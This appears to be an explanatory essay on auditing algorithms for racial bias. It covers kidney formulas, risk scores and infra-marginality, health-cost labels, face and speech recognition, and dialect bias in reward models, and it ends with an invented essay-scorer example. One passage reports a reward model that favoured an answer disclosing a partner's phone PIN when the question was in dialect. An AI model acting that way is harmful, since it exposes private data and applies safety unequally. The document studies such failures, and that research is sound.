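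Whether formulas for kidney function should include race is a well-known dispute. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and some older formulas raise the estimate if the patient is Black. Suppose such a formula adds 16%, and doctors diagnose kidney disease below 60. A white patient with an estimate of 55 gets the diagnosis, while a Black patient with the same blood test gets an estimate of 64 and does not. If the auditor takes labels from this formula, a model that gives the two patients 55 and 64 is right both times. If the labels come from a formula without race, at least one of those answers is wrong, because both patients have the same correct estimate.

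Newer formulas that leave out race are now recommended, but most raters in the study by Pfohl and colleagues did not report bias when Med-PaLM 2 recommended the older kind. Critics of race adjustment argue that race is a crude stand-in for biology and that a higher estimate can delay treatment. But Wang and colleagues cite research by Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson, who found that race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality. For example, if hospitals record family histories less completely for Black patients, an algorithm that leaves out race may give a missing entry the wrong weight.

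Part of the kidney dispute is factual. Clinicians can measure kidney function more directly, and an auditor who used those measurements as labels could check which formula makes smaller errors for Black patients. Two patients with equally healthy kidneys would then have the same label, and race would again be only evidence about a quantity the formula doesn't observe. People could still disagree about whether a formula should use race, even if using it made the formula more accurate.

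Some supposed differences between groups are false, but experts may not notice. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the misconception that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged it. Young and Matthews cite a study of white medical trainees, half of whom accepted false claims about how Black and white bodies differ. Labels from such raters could make a biased system look accurate, so auditors should check the labels against current medical evidence. Where informed experts still disagree, auditors can score the disputed pairs under each set of labels and report both results separately from those for the other pairs.

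## Why accuracy can differ between groups that a system treats alike

A stratified accuracy audit can find a gap between groups that a system treats alike, even when everyone accepts the labels. This can happen when one group has more people whose outcomes are harder to predict.

Suppose a court uses software to estimate each defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released before trial, and detains everyone who scores above 0.5. The software gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.6, and both are calibrated in each group, so 20% of the people who score 0.2 would commit a violent crime if released, and 60% of those who score 0.6 would. Group A has 50 people at each score, and group B has 80 people at 0.2 and 20 at 0.6.

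| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released (score 0.2) | 10 would offend, 40 would not | 16 would offend, 64 would not |
| Detained (score 0.6) | 30 would offend, 20 would not | 12 would offend, 8 would not |
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60, or 33% | 8 of 72, or 11% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40, or 25% | 16 of 28, or 57% |

The court makes the same decision for any two people with the same score, whatever their group. Yet it detains a third of the harmless people in group A and only a ninth of those in group B. It releases most of the dangerous people in group B but only a quarter of those in group A. These differences arise entirely because the groups have different shares of people at each level of risk.

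### Infra-marginality

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and a test for equal standards uses people close to it to check whether the court starts detaining members of both groups at the same level of risk. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even if the threshold is the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that risk distributions generally differ between groups, so a court that holds everyone to one standard should expect unequal error rates.

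One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white ones. The developers replied that its high-risk labels were right equally often for both races, and so were its low-risk labels. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect tool generally cannot have both equal false positive and false negative rates across groups and equally accurate labels.

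Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each Broward County defendant's risk of arrest for another violent offence. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested for one, so the risk distributions of the two groups had to differ. The estimates ranked people about equally well in both groups. When a defendant who was arrested for another violent offence was compared with one who was not, the first had the higher estimated risk 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants.

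Corbett-Davies and Goel then worked out what equal false positive rates would require. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes 25% the right risk threshold for everyone. The least harmful way to equalise the rates is to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence in their paper reverses these figures, but only this order fits the rest of their argument.) The court would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk and release Black defendants with a 30% risk. Since most victims of violence know their attacker, Corbett-Davies and Goel expect the lenient threshold to harm mostly Black communities, while the strict one harms low-risk white defendants.

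A group's false positive rate can fall without making the group better off. Suppose the police start arresting 60 more people from group A who pose no danger, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate in group A falls from 20 in 60 to 20 in 120, but nobody is better off and 60 more people have an arrest on their record. Worse predictions can also lower the rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel made Black defendants' scores progressively less informative by averaging high and low scores together, which moved many people below the threshold. The two groups' false positive rates became equal when the Black defendants' scores were barely better than random.

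In a longer 2023 version, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors conclude that imposing the usual mathematical definitions of fairness typically leads to policies that are worse for everyone concerned than an available alternative.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the risk distributions may result from injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but consider it misleading to call software unfair for estimating present risk correctly. This is a reasonable defense of the software, but it is less convincing for the court, which does not have to detain everyone above a certain risk and could offer supervision or treatment instead. Using a single threshold also means treating mistakes as equally harmful to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining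 someone without children, which could justify different thresholds.

Another objection is that the shape of a risk distribution depends on what information the developer uses, and a developer can discriminate by leaving some out. Suppose the 50 people in group A with a score of 0.6 are really 25 people with a risk of 0.3 and 25 with a risk of 0.9, and the software gives them all the average because it ignores their employment history. The score is still calibrated, since 60% of the 50 would offend. But the court detains 25 people whom it would release if the software took employment history into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks refused loans to people in Black neighbourhoods whatever their individual finances.

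An auditor who finds unequal error rates cannot dismiss them just because the scores are calibrated. They also have to check whether the developer left out information that would separate low-risk from high-risk people in one group.

Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, propose a measure of how far a system departs from a single standard:

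degree of infra-marginality = share of people whose decision differs from the one they would get if the same threshold applied to everyone's true risk.

If 0.2 and 0.6 are the true risks in the court example, the degree of infra-marginality is zero in both groups. The errors of 30% and 24% are then unavoidable, because nobody can know which of the people with a 60% risk will offend. Biswas and colleagues prove that a system's error rate and its degree of infra-marginality differ by at most a fixed amount, which depends only on the data. In the court example that amount equals the unavoidable error, 0.30 for group A and 0.24 for group B. Making a system more accurate for each group therefore tends to bring it closer to a single standard. When the researchers trained systems to satisfy group fairness criteria such as equal selection rates, the systems moved further from that standard.

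Nobody observes true risk, so for their tests on real data, Biswas and colleagues instead used the predictions of a model with access to all the recorded features. If those features leave out something important about one group, the predictions will be wrong for that group too.

### Four ways in which groups differ

Auditors who know how the groups' data differ can often predict which measures will differ between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple cases. The examples here are illustrative.

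- **Covariate shift.** The groups have different features, but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome. One group may be older, for instance, while 70-year-olds in both groups have the same risk of a stroke.
- **Outcome shift.** The features are distributed in the same way, but the same features go with different risks because of something nobody recorded, such as air pollution where one group lives.
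- **Label shift.** The outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Flu may be spreading in one town and not in the next, with identical symptoms.
- **Presentation shift.** The outcome is equally common in both groups but looks different, as when a rash is red on light skin and brown or purple on dark skin.

Covariate and outcome shift apply when the features help cause the outcome, as age helps cause strokes. Label and presentation shift apply when the outcome causes the features, as flu causes a fever. Real groups often differ in more than one of these ways.

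Pfohl and colleagues then ask which measures must be equal across groups if the predictor is the best possible one. The answer also depends on whether the predictor uses group membership:

| How the groups differ | Equal for the best predictor without group membership | Equal for the best predictor with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibration | Calibration |
| Outcome shift | Neither calibration nor error rates | Calibration |
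| Label shift | False positive and false negative rates | Calibration |
| Presentation shift | Neither calibration nor error rates | Calibration |

In each of these cases, the best predictor can be more accurate for one group than for another. Under label shift, for example, suppose a flu test detects 90% of infections and correctly clears 80% of healthy people in each of two towns. If 10% of people in the first town and 40% in the second have flu, the test is right for 81% of people in the first town and 84% in the second. A positive result is right 33% of the time in the first town and 75% in the second. A doctor who takes the town into account can give each patient a correct probability, but decisions based on those probabilities will usually have different error rates in the two towns.

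Under covariate shift, an auditor should usually expect unequal false positive rates even from the best predictor. Under outcome shift, unequal calibration usually means that the predictor needs either group membership or the missing information that explains why outcomes differ between the groups. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, adding group membership improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the other features already revealed the group.

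### Comparing groups with the same mix of cases

An auditor can check how much of an accuracy gap comes from the mix of cases. Pfohl and colleagues choose a variable, such as the risk score, and weight the whole population so that it has the same mix of values as the group being checked. Each person's weight is proportional to that group's share of the people with the same value. They then compare the group with the weighted population, and repeat this for each group.

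In the court example, 130 people have a score of 0.2, and 50 of them belong to group A, so each gets a weight of 50/130. The 70 people with a score of 0.6 each get a weight of 50/70. The weighted population then consists of equal parts of the two scores, like group A. Since the court is right about 80% of the people at 0.2 and 60% of those at 0.6, its accuracy on the weighted population is

(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 70%,

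the same as for group A. With group B's mix the figure is 76%, the same as for group B. The mix of scores therefore explains the whole six-point gap.

The method can also reveal a problem that the plain comparison hides. Suppose that 30% of the people in group B with a score of 0.2 would offend, instead of 20%. The court's accuracy for group B falls to 68%, only two points below group A. But the court is right about 80% of low-scoring people in group A and only 70% of those in group B. When the population is weighted to match group B's mix of scores, its accuracy is 71.1%, so group B does 3.1 points worse than its mix would predict, while group A does 3.1 points better than its own mix would predict.

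The auditor has to choose the right variable to match on. If the system does not use group membership, matching on the features explains the gap under covariate shift, but under label shift the auditor should match on the true outcome. Gayed's comparison of essays with similar human scores takes the second approach, and it assumes that essays of the same quality have similar features whoever wrote them. If the system makes the best use of group membership, matching on its scores explains the gap in every case.

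Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on two prediction tasks with American census data, without knowing how the racial and ethnic groups differed. Matching on the features explained much of the difference in performance on the first task, predicting who earned more than $50,000. It explained less on the second, predicting who had public health insurance, where adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. The insurance task therefore seems to involve more than covariate shift.

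A weighted comparison can also hide avoidable faults in a system. Suppose a developer trains a system on very few people from one group, and the system misreads features that are common in that group. It will make the same mistakes about anyone else with those features, so the accuracy gap disappears once the auditor matches on them, even though better training data could have prevented the mistakes. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such errors from unavoidable ones, and recommend using it alongside the ordinary figures.

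### Labels that hide harm

All of these methods compare a system's outputs with its labels, so they cannot detect harm that comes from the labels themselves. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case in software that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and doctors. The industry estimates that software of this type covers roughly 200 million people a year.

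The developers wanted to predict which patients would need the most care, but trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is easy to obtain from insurance claims and usually rises with illness. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they have less access to care. Predicted cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

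Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's scores, the insurance claims and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

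Across all patients, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 compared with $7,540). Using cost as the label therefore understated how ill they were relative to white patients. They also visited emergency departments almost twice as often and had fewer ordinary outpatient appointments.

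A stratified accuracy audit that used cost as the label could miss this harm. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the hospital spends $20,000 on the white patient and $16,000 on the Black one. Software that predicts both costs exactly makes no errors in either group, but if the programme accepts patients with predicted costs above $18,000, only the white patient gets in. A paired audit that changed the patient's stated race might also find nothing, since the software could produce this result without using race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the harm because they compared the scores with a second label, the patients' health.

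In criminal justice, the usual label is an arrest or conviction, because nobody records crimes that the police never learn about. Americans from racial minorities who commit drug crimes are more likely to be arrested for them than white Americans who do. A system trained to predict any new arrest may therefore overstate the danger that Black defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime instead, because the racial mix of people arrested for violence is close to the mix of offenders that victims report. Their Broward County estimates use this label, so their argument about risk distributions depends partly on its accuracy.

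Errors in the features are easier to correct than errors in the label. Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, but the Black defendant has been arrested for it more often. A system that gives every past arrest the same weight will overestimate the Black defendant's risk. If the label is accurate and the developer lets the system use race, the system can learn that a drug arrest is weaker evidence of risk for a Black defendant and give it less weight. It can't learn this correction from a label that has the same bias.

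### Outcomes that nobody observes

Records of past cases can also mislead because they leave people out. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Similarly, courts don't know what the defendants they detain would have done if released.

Suppose 100 applicants in each of two groups have the same 20% risk of default. In each group 20 people default and 80 repay, but the file loses some of the repayments:

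| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Repayments in the file | 40 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Default rate in the file | 33% | 50% |
| True default rate | 20% | 20% |

A system trained on this file will predict a default risk of 33% for group A and 50% for group B. An auditor who tests it on the same file will find it perfectly calibrated in both groups, although it overstates the risk of both and penalises group B.

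The errors in the predictions depend on what determines who is in the file. If the file had lost half the repayments in both groups, the predictions would be too high but equal. According to Pfohl and colleagues, the best predictor that uses group membership remains correct for everyone if inclusion depends only on group membership or only on recorded features. The predictions become unequal when inclusion depends on both the outcome and the group, as it does here. The auditor can't detect this from the file alone, so they need to find out how the bank collected the data.

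Biswas and colleagues suggest making a fraction of decisions at random, so that the bank also learns the outcomes of some people it would normally reject. Where that would be too risky or unfair, researchers can sometimes use existing variation. If one judge releases more people than another and cases are assigned to them roughly at random, the lenient judge's records show what happened to some defendants whom the strict judge would have detained.

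A sample can also be unrepresentative of places other than the one it came from. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System using data on 452 defendants in Ohio, and courts across the country later adopted it. An audit in Ohio would be weak evidence about the system's errors elsewhere, because both the defendants and the relation between their records and their behaviour may differ.

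### Gender Shades and the matched faces

The choice of test data has been especially important in research on face analysis. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of members of six national parliaments in Africa and northern Europe, so that their sample had enough lighter- and darker-skinned people of both sexes. They then tested three commercial systems that classified people in photographs as male or female. The highest error rate among the systems was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

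The result clearly showed that the systems performed poorly on darker-skinned women in this sample, but it did not establish that skin colour was the reason, because the women also differed in other ways. For instance, hardly any of the lighter-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, while it was more common among the darker-skinned women. A system that treats short hair as a sign that someone is a man would therefore make more errors on darker-skinned women even if it ignored skin colour.

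In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these explanations with artificial faces. They used an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They had people describe 5,000 generated faces, and used the descriptions to work out how to change the numbers so that, for example, the skin became darker while other features stayed roughly the same. They then created 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

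An artificial face has no true gender, so the researchers used the judgement of five human annotators as the label. Annotators also rated skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake the image looked. The researchers removed unrealistic and ambiguous images and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces. The study is a paired accuracy test of the kind described earlier.

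They tested two gender classifiers that they had trained themselves on public collections of photographs. On a copy of the parliamentary sample, both did significantly worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, as the commercial systems had. On the matched faces the pattern was different:

| Feature | Parliamentary photographs | Matched artificial faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More errors on women | More errors on women |
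| Skin colour | Far more errors on dark-skinned women | No consistent effect |
| Hair length | Too few short-haired light-skinned women and long-haired men to tell | More errors on women with short hair |
| Age, facial hair | Not separated from the other features | Clear effects |

A statistical analysis that accounted for all the annotated features also found that make-up had a significant effect and skin colour a negligible one. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the link between hair length, skin colour and gender in the parliamentary photographs probably explains why the two tests disagree. The parliamentary sample suggests training the system on more dark-skinned women, while the matched faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race to the training data.

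The matched faces sometimes differed in features the researchers had not meant to change. When they lengthened a man's hair, the generator sometimes added a beard, which may explain why longer hair did not cause more errors on men. When they turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, the generator tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise these faces as female, which might have hidden some of its difficulty with dark-skinned women. Nobody had annotated earrings, so the analysis could not correct for them. The generator had also learned mainly from white faces. The researchers did not test the commercial systems on the artificial faces, so their results do not show what caused those systems' errors in 2017.

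### Is hair length a confounder?

Statisticians would usually call hair length a confounder here, meaning another difference between the groups that distorts the apparent effect of skin colour. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women in a test set have short hair and 10% of the light-skinned women do, then

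error rate for dark-skinned women = (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 17%

error rate for light-skinned women = (0.1 × 20%) + (0.9 × 5%) = 6.5%.

Matching the women on hair length would reduce the 10.5-point gap to zero. Zero is the correct answer for an engineer who wants to know what affects the classifier's output, because changing only a woman's skin colour would not change how often the classifier was wrong about her.

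The 10.5-point gap affects the women who use the product, whatever its cause. Hair is also part of how people recognise and present race and gender, so someone who holds the "thick" view of race described earlier would object to treating hair as a nuisance to remove. In Leavitt's terms, the matched test estimates an all-else-equal effect, while the gap in the natural sample is closer to a within-race effect.

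But the size of the gap in a natural sample depends on whose photographs the auditor uses. Politicians in six countries do not represent the users of a product in the United States. If 40% of the product's dark-skinned female users and 20% of its light-skinned female users had short hair, the same classifier's error rates would be 11% and 8%, a gap of three points. Balakrishnan and colleagues see an advantage in matched faces because the results describe the algorithm and not one population. To estimate the harm to a particular population, the auditor still needs to know how common each feature is in that population or to test a representative sample.

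Neither kind of test shows by itself why a system has trouble with certain faces. In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) point out that an accuracy gap can result from the choice of features or learning method as well as from a shortage of training examples from one group. They developed a test for such a shortage that needs only access to the system's outputs and some knowledge of how its developers trained it. The auditor trains imitation models on balanced data and checks whether the real system differs from them more for one group than for another. The method detected under-representation well in experiments, but it relies on the system performing better on people similar to those in its training data.

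### Recognising faces

Matching does not always make a racial gap disappear. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) applied the method to a different task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A system can get this wrong by treating two different people as the same person or by treating two pictures of one person as different people.

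The researchers generated 100 basic faces and made six versions of each, one male and one female for each of three apparent races (white, Black and East Asian). They varied pose, lighting, age and expression in the same way for every version. This gave them 12,000 pairs of pictures meant to show one person and 36,000 meant to show two different people of the same race and gender. Nine annotators judged each pair, and their combined judgement served as the label.

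Three publicly available research models were all less accurate on the Black and East Asian faces than on the white ones. Differences in pose, lighting, age or expression are unlikely to explain this, since the researchers varied them in the same way for every group. Human annotators' judgements of how similar the pairs looked did not differ significantly between the groups, which is evidence against the generator having made the Black and East Asian faces more alike and so harder to tell apart. But changing a face's apparent race alters both its shape and its colour, so the experiment does not show which of these made the models less accurate.

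### Recognising speech

Speech recognition has a similar problem, because speakers differ in what they say and how they say it. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and co-authors tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The average rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

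Many of the Black speakers used African American Language, so its grammar and vocabulary might have caused more errors. To test this, the researchers compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was equally large, which suggests that the systems had trouble with the Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm. This comparison is less strict than changing one feature of a single recording, because the voices and recording conditions could still differ.

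It would make little sense to treat pronunciation as a confounder and match the speakers on that too, because a speech recogniser is supposed to understand people with different accents. Matching on accent would remove the failure that the auditor wants to measure. Matching on background noise is reasonable if the noise comes from the researchers' equipment. But if one group of users makes calls from noisier places, an auditor should report the results both with and without matching.

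Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African American users whose voice devices often misunderstood them and found that the errors also made them feel like outsiders.

Systems that identify who is speaking can have racial gaps in accuracy too. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* tested the March 2021 version of Microsoft's speaker recognition service on matched recordings. The service correctly identified white speakers 78% of the time on average, Latino speakers 70%, Black speakers 66% and Asian speakers 61%. The service could handle only 24 speakers, so a few unusual voices may have strongly affected these averages.

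These face and speech results all come from systems released in 2023 or earlier. They are good evidence that such gaps can occur, but auditors need new tests to measure the gaps in the products people use in 2026.

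## Running both designs on one system

AI systems can be less accurate on African American Language, as speech recognisers were, and they can also give a text a lower score because it uses that language. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested the same 17 systems for both harms.

The systems were reward models, which take a prompt and a possible answer and return a score for how good the answer is. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one, until it usually gives the chosen answer the higher score. They then adjust a chatbot towards answers that score well, so a bias in the reward model can spread to the chatbot. Five of the 17 systems were chatbots that developers had trained directly on such choices. For these, the researchers scored each answer by how much the training had raised its probability.

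### Accuracy and scores in two dialects

Mire and colleagues took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and most of the text is in standard English. Software then translated the items into African American Language by applying ten grammar rules and respelling some words to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

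A model is right on an item if it scores the better answer above the worse one. The models were right on 70% to 89% of the items in standard English. All 17 did worse on the translations, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the PIN question was in standard English, but favoured an answer that gave out a PIN when the question was translated. This is a paired accuracy test, not a stratified accuracy audit, because the researchers did not collect prompts and answers written by speakers of the dialect.

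The researchers also compared the scores themselves. They report the paired gap as an effect size, d, which divides the average difference by a standard deviation so that models with different scales are comparable. A positive d means the model favoured standard English. On the translated answers, d was positive for every model, from 0.44 to 1.03. On a separate collection of human-written pairs, it ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Five of the models show how little these results have to do with one another:

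| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | d, software translations | d, human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | −7 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | −6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

RM-Mistral-7B had the largest score penalty on the translations, but its drop in accuracy was too small to be significant. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat had the smallest penalty and one of the larger drops. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the penalty and the drop is about −0.2, so neither predicts the other well.

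A model can penalize a dialect without losing accuracy on the test, because the test compares two answers in the same dialect. If a model scores the better answer 8 and the worse one 6 in standard English, and takes a point off each when they are written in another dialect, the scores become 7 and 5 and the model still ranks them correctly. The penalty matters when someone compares answers across dialects or applies a fixed cutoff.

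Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found the same separation between languages, using professional translations of RewardBench into 22 languages. On safety items, one reward model chose the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With one cutoff for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Answers in languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores, although models tend to perform worse in those languages. An auditor therefore can't assume that a system will give lower scores to a group whose language it handles badly.

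### What the human-written pairs change

Of the 2,365 pairs in the human-written collection, 2,019 are tweets in African American Language with standard versions that people wrote, and 346 come from other online sources and transcribed speech. Six of the 17 models significantly favoured the standard versions, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. The average d was about −0.07, compared with 0.68 for the software translations.

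One possible reason is that the software produced unconvincing dialect. Speakers who reviewed social media posts altered by the respelling rules rated them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A program that estimates how closely a text matches the language of different communities gave the translated answers an average of about 0.60 for white speech and 0.10 for African American Language, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the human-written dialect texts. The models may therefore have penalised a mixture of formal chatbot prose and altered spelling that few people would write.

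The direction of the rewriting may also matter. The RewardBench texts were rewritten from standard English into dialect, while the tweets were rewritten from dialect into standard English. If models give rewritten text lower scores, whatever the dialect, that would exaggerate the preference for standard English in RewardBench and hide it in the tweets.

But the human-written pairs have weaknesses too. They are mostly tweets, which reward models rarely score, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt. The three strongest preferences for African American Language all came from the chatbots whose scores the researchers calculated from probabilities, so the scoring method may have affected the result. The human-written pairs are therefore weak evidence that models treat answers in the dialect fairly in normal use. The software translations are also weak evidence of a bias against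 the dialect as people write it.

Mire and colleagues also tested which dialect the models favoured in replies. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored answers in standard English higher than answers translated into African American Language, with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.85. Training with such models would teach a chatbot to answer in standard English whatever dialect the user writes in. Whether that harms users depends partly on which dialect they want the chatbot to use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English.

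### Do the labels survive translation?

The accuracy result depends on the assumption that the answer that was better in standard English is still better after translation. Mire and colleagues state this assumption and checked it informally. It could fail if the rules garbled one answer more than the other, or if speakers of the dialect would have chosen differently from the original annotators.

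A fairly small number of changed labels would be enough to explain the result. The models were right about 78% of the standard items on average. Suppose translation reversed the correct choice in a random 7% of the items, and a model kept making exactly the same choices as before. Its measured accuracy would be

(0.93 × 78%) + (0.07 × 22%) ≈ 74%,

a drop of 4 points without any change in its behaviour. Nobody has shown that 7% of the labels changed, but the published test cannot rule it out.

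Questions with one correct answer avoid most of this problem, because a sum has the same answer in any dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used an adapted version of ReDial, a set of reasoning problems that speakers of African American Language had rewritten from standard English. Language models' accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower in the dialect. Random typing errors and translations into other languages lowered accuracy by only 0.04 to 1.23 points, so text changes in general are unlikely to explain the larger drop. This supports the accuracy finding of Mire and colleagues, although these models were solving problems rather than choosing between answers.

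Yang also tested ten reward models on the same problems and found much smaller gaps in scores, with effect sizes no larger than 0.25. On average, the models favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American Language for logic and planning problems. These results are compatible with the larger penalties in the earlier study because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same.

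Averages can hide such reversals. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favour text that goes against stereotypes of race and religion but favour text that fits stereotypes of gender and profession, and that these preferences cancel out in the overall score.

### A combined procedure for an essay scorer

For an essay scorer, an auditor can use real essays to find out how large a disparity is and altered essays to find out what causes it. Suppose a school district audits a system that scores essays from 1 to 6. All the figures in this example are invented:

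| Test | Result for Black students compared with white students |
|---|---|
| Signed errors on real essays | 0.30 points lower |
| Signed errors within quality levels | 0.25 points lower |
| Name swaps | 0.05 points lower with a Black name |
| Dialect rewrites | 0.20 points lower in African American Language |
| Real essays without names, within quality levels | 0.22 points lower |

To measure errors on real essays, the auditor draws a representative sample, has trained raters score it without seeing names, and reports the mean signed error and the average size of the errors for each group. The auditor must give the raters and the system the same text. Gayed found that only two of 12,100 essays were rated high by his scorer and low by human raters. Both broke off mid-sentence in the public data, so the raters may have had text that the scorer did not.

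**Errors within quality levels.** The auditor then compares essays with similar human scores. Suppose the system rarely gives high scores and therefore underrates strong essays whoever writes them, and Black students wrote more of the strong essays in this sample:

| Human score | White students: share of essays | White students: signed error | Black students: share of essays | Black students: signed error |
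|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 75% | −0.10 | 50% | −0.35 |
| 4 to 6 | 25% | −0.30 | 50% | −0.55 |
| All | 100% | −0.15 | 100% | −0.45 |

The overall gap is 0.30 points, but within each level it is 0.25. The other 0.05 comes from the mix of strong and weak essays. The auditor should use narrower levels if there are enough essays.

**Name swaps.** The auditor has the system score each essay under a Black and a white name. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a small demonstration of this kind, in which ChatGPT gave different scores to identical third-grade essays attributed to a Black or a white student. A demonstration that small cannot separate an effect of race from the noise floor. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about

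(2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784 essays.

The auditor should also run placebo swaps, which replace a name with another from the same group. Vohra and Ravikiran included placebo sets in their ranking test to estimate how often their method would show a racial effect where none could exist. Here the auditor can divide the white names at random into two made-up groups and compare their scores. A large gap would mean that individual names matter or that the analysis is faulty. The auditor can also plant a disparity in the placebo pairs by taking one point off a random 5% of one made-up group's scores. The analysis should then show a gap of about 0.05.

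Speakers of African American Language should write the dialect versions, or at least check them. They need to judge whether the meaning, the strength of the argument and the tone have stayed the same, and whether the text sounds like something a student would write. Tone is easy to overlook, but in *Style over Substance?* (2026), LLMs that reviewed scientific papers favoured confident rewrites over hesitant ones 1.3 to 7 times as often as the reverse, even though they gave nearly the same average scores to native and non-native wording. If a dialect rewrite also makes a student sound less sure, the auditor may wrongly attribute a penalty for hesitation to the dialect.

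To separate dialect from the effect of rewriting, the auditor can start with some essays in each dialect and rewrite them in the other. If rewriting lowers scores by the same amount in both directions, then

gap for essays first written in standard English = dialect penalty + rewriting penalty

gap for essays first written in African American Language = dialect penalty − rewriting penalty.

The dialect penalty is the average of the two gaps, 0.28 and 0.12, which is 0.20. The rewriting penalty is half their difference, 0.08. An auditor who used only the standard essays would have overstated the dialect penalty by 40%.

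Another check is to translate a text into the other dialect and back. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did this with 17,479 tweets and asked six models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then kept only tweets whose back-translation received the same label as the original from a given model and sounded natural to speakers of the dialect. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement between dialects remained, so changes in meaning during translation probably explain only a small part of it. Depending on the model, the standard English version still received a different label for 13% to 48% of these tweets. These are flip rates, so they do not show which dialect the models judged more favourably.

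A perfect rewrite deserves the same score as the original if the scoring guide covers only argument and evidence, as in this example. If the guide also requires standard grammar, the rewrite may deserve a lower score. Raters should then score both versions, and the auditor should subtract the difference between the raters' two scores from the system's paired gap. If the paired gap is 0.20 points and the raters mark the dialect version down by 0.15, the system marks it down by 0.05 more than the guide requires. The audit cannot settle whether schools should penalise African American Language at all, but separate scores for grammar and content would show where the points were lost.

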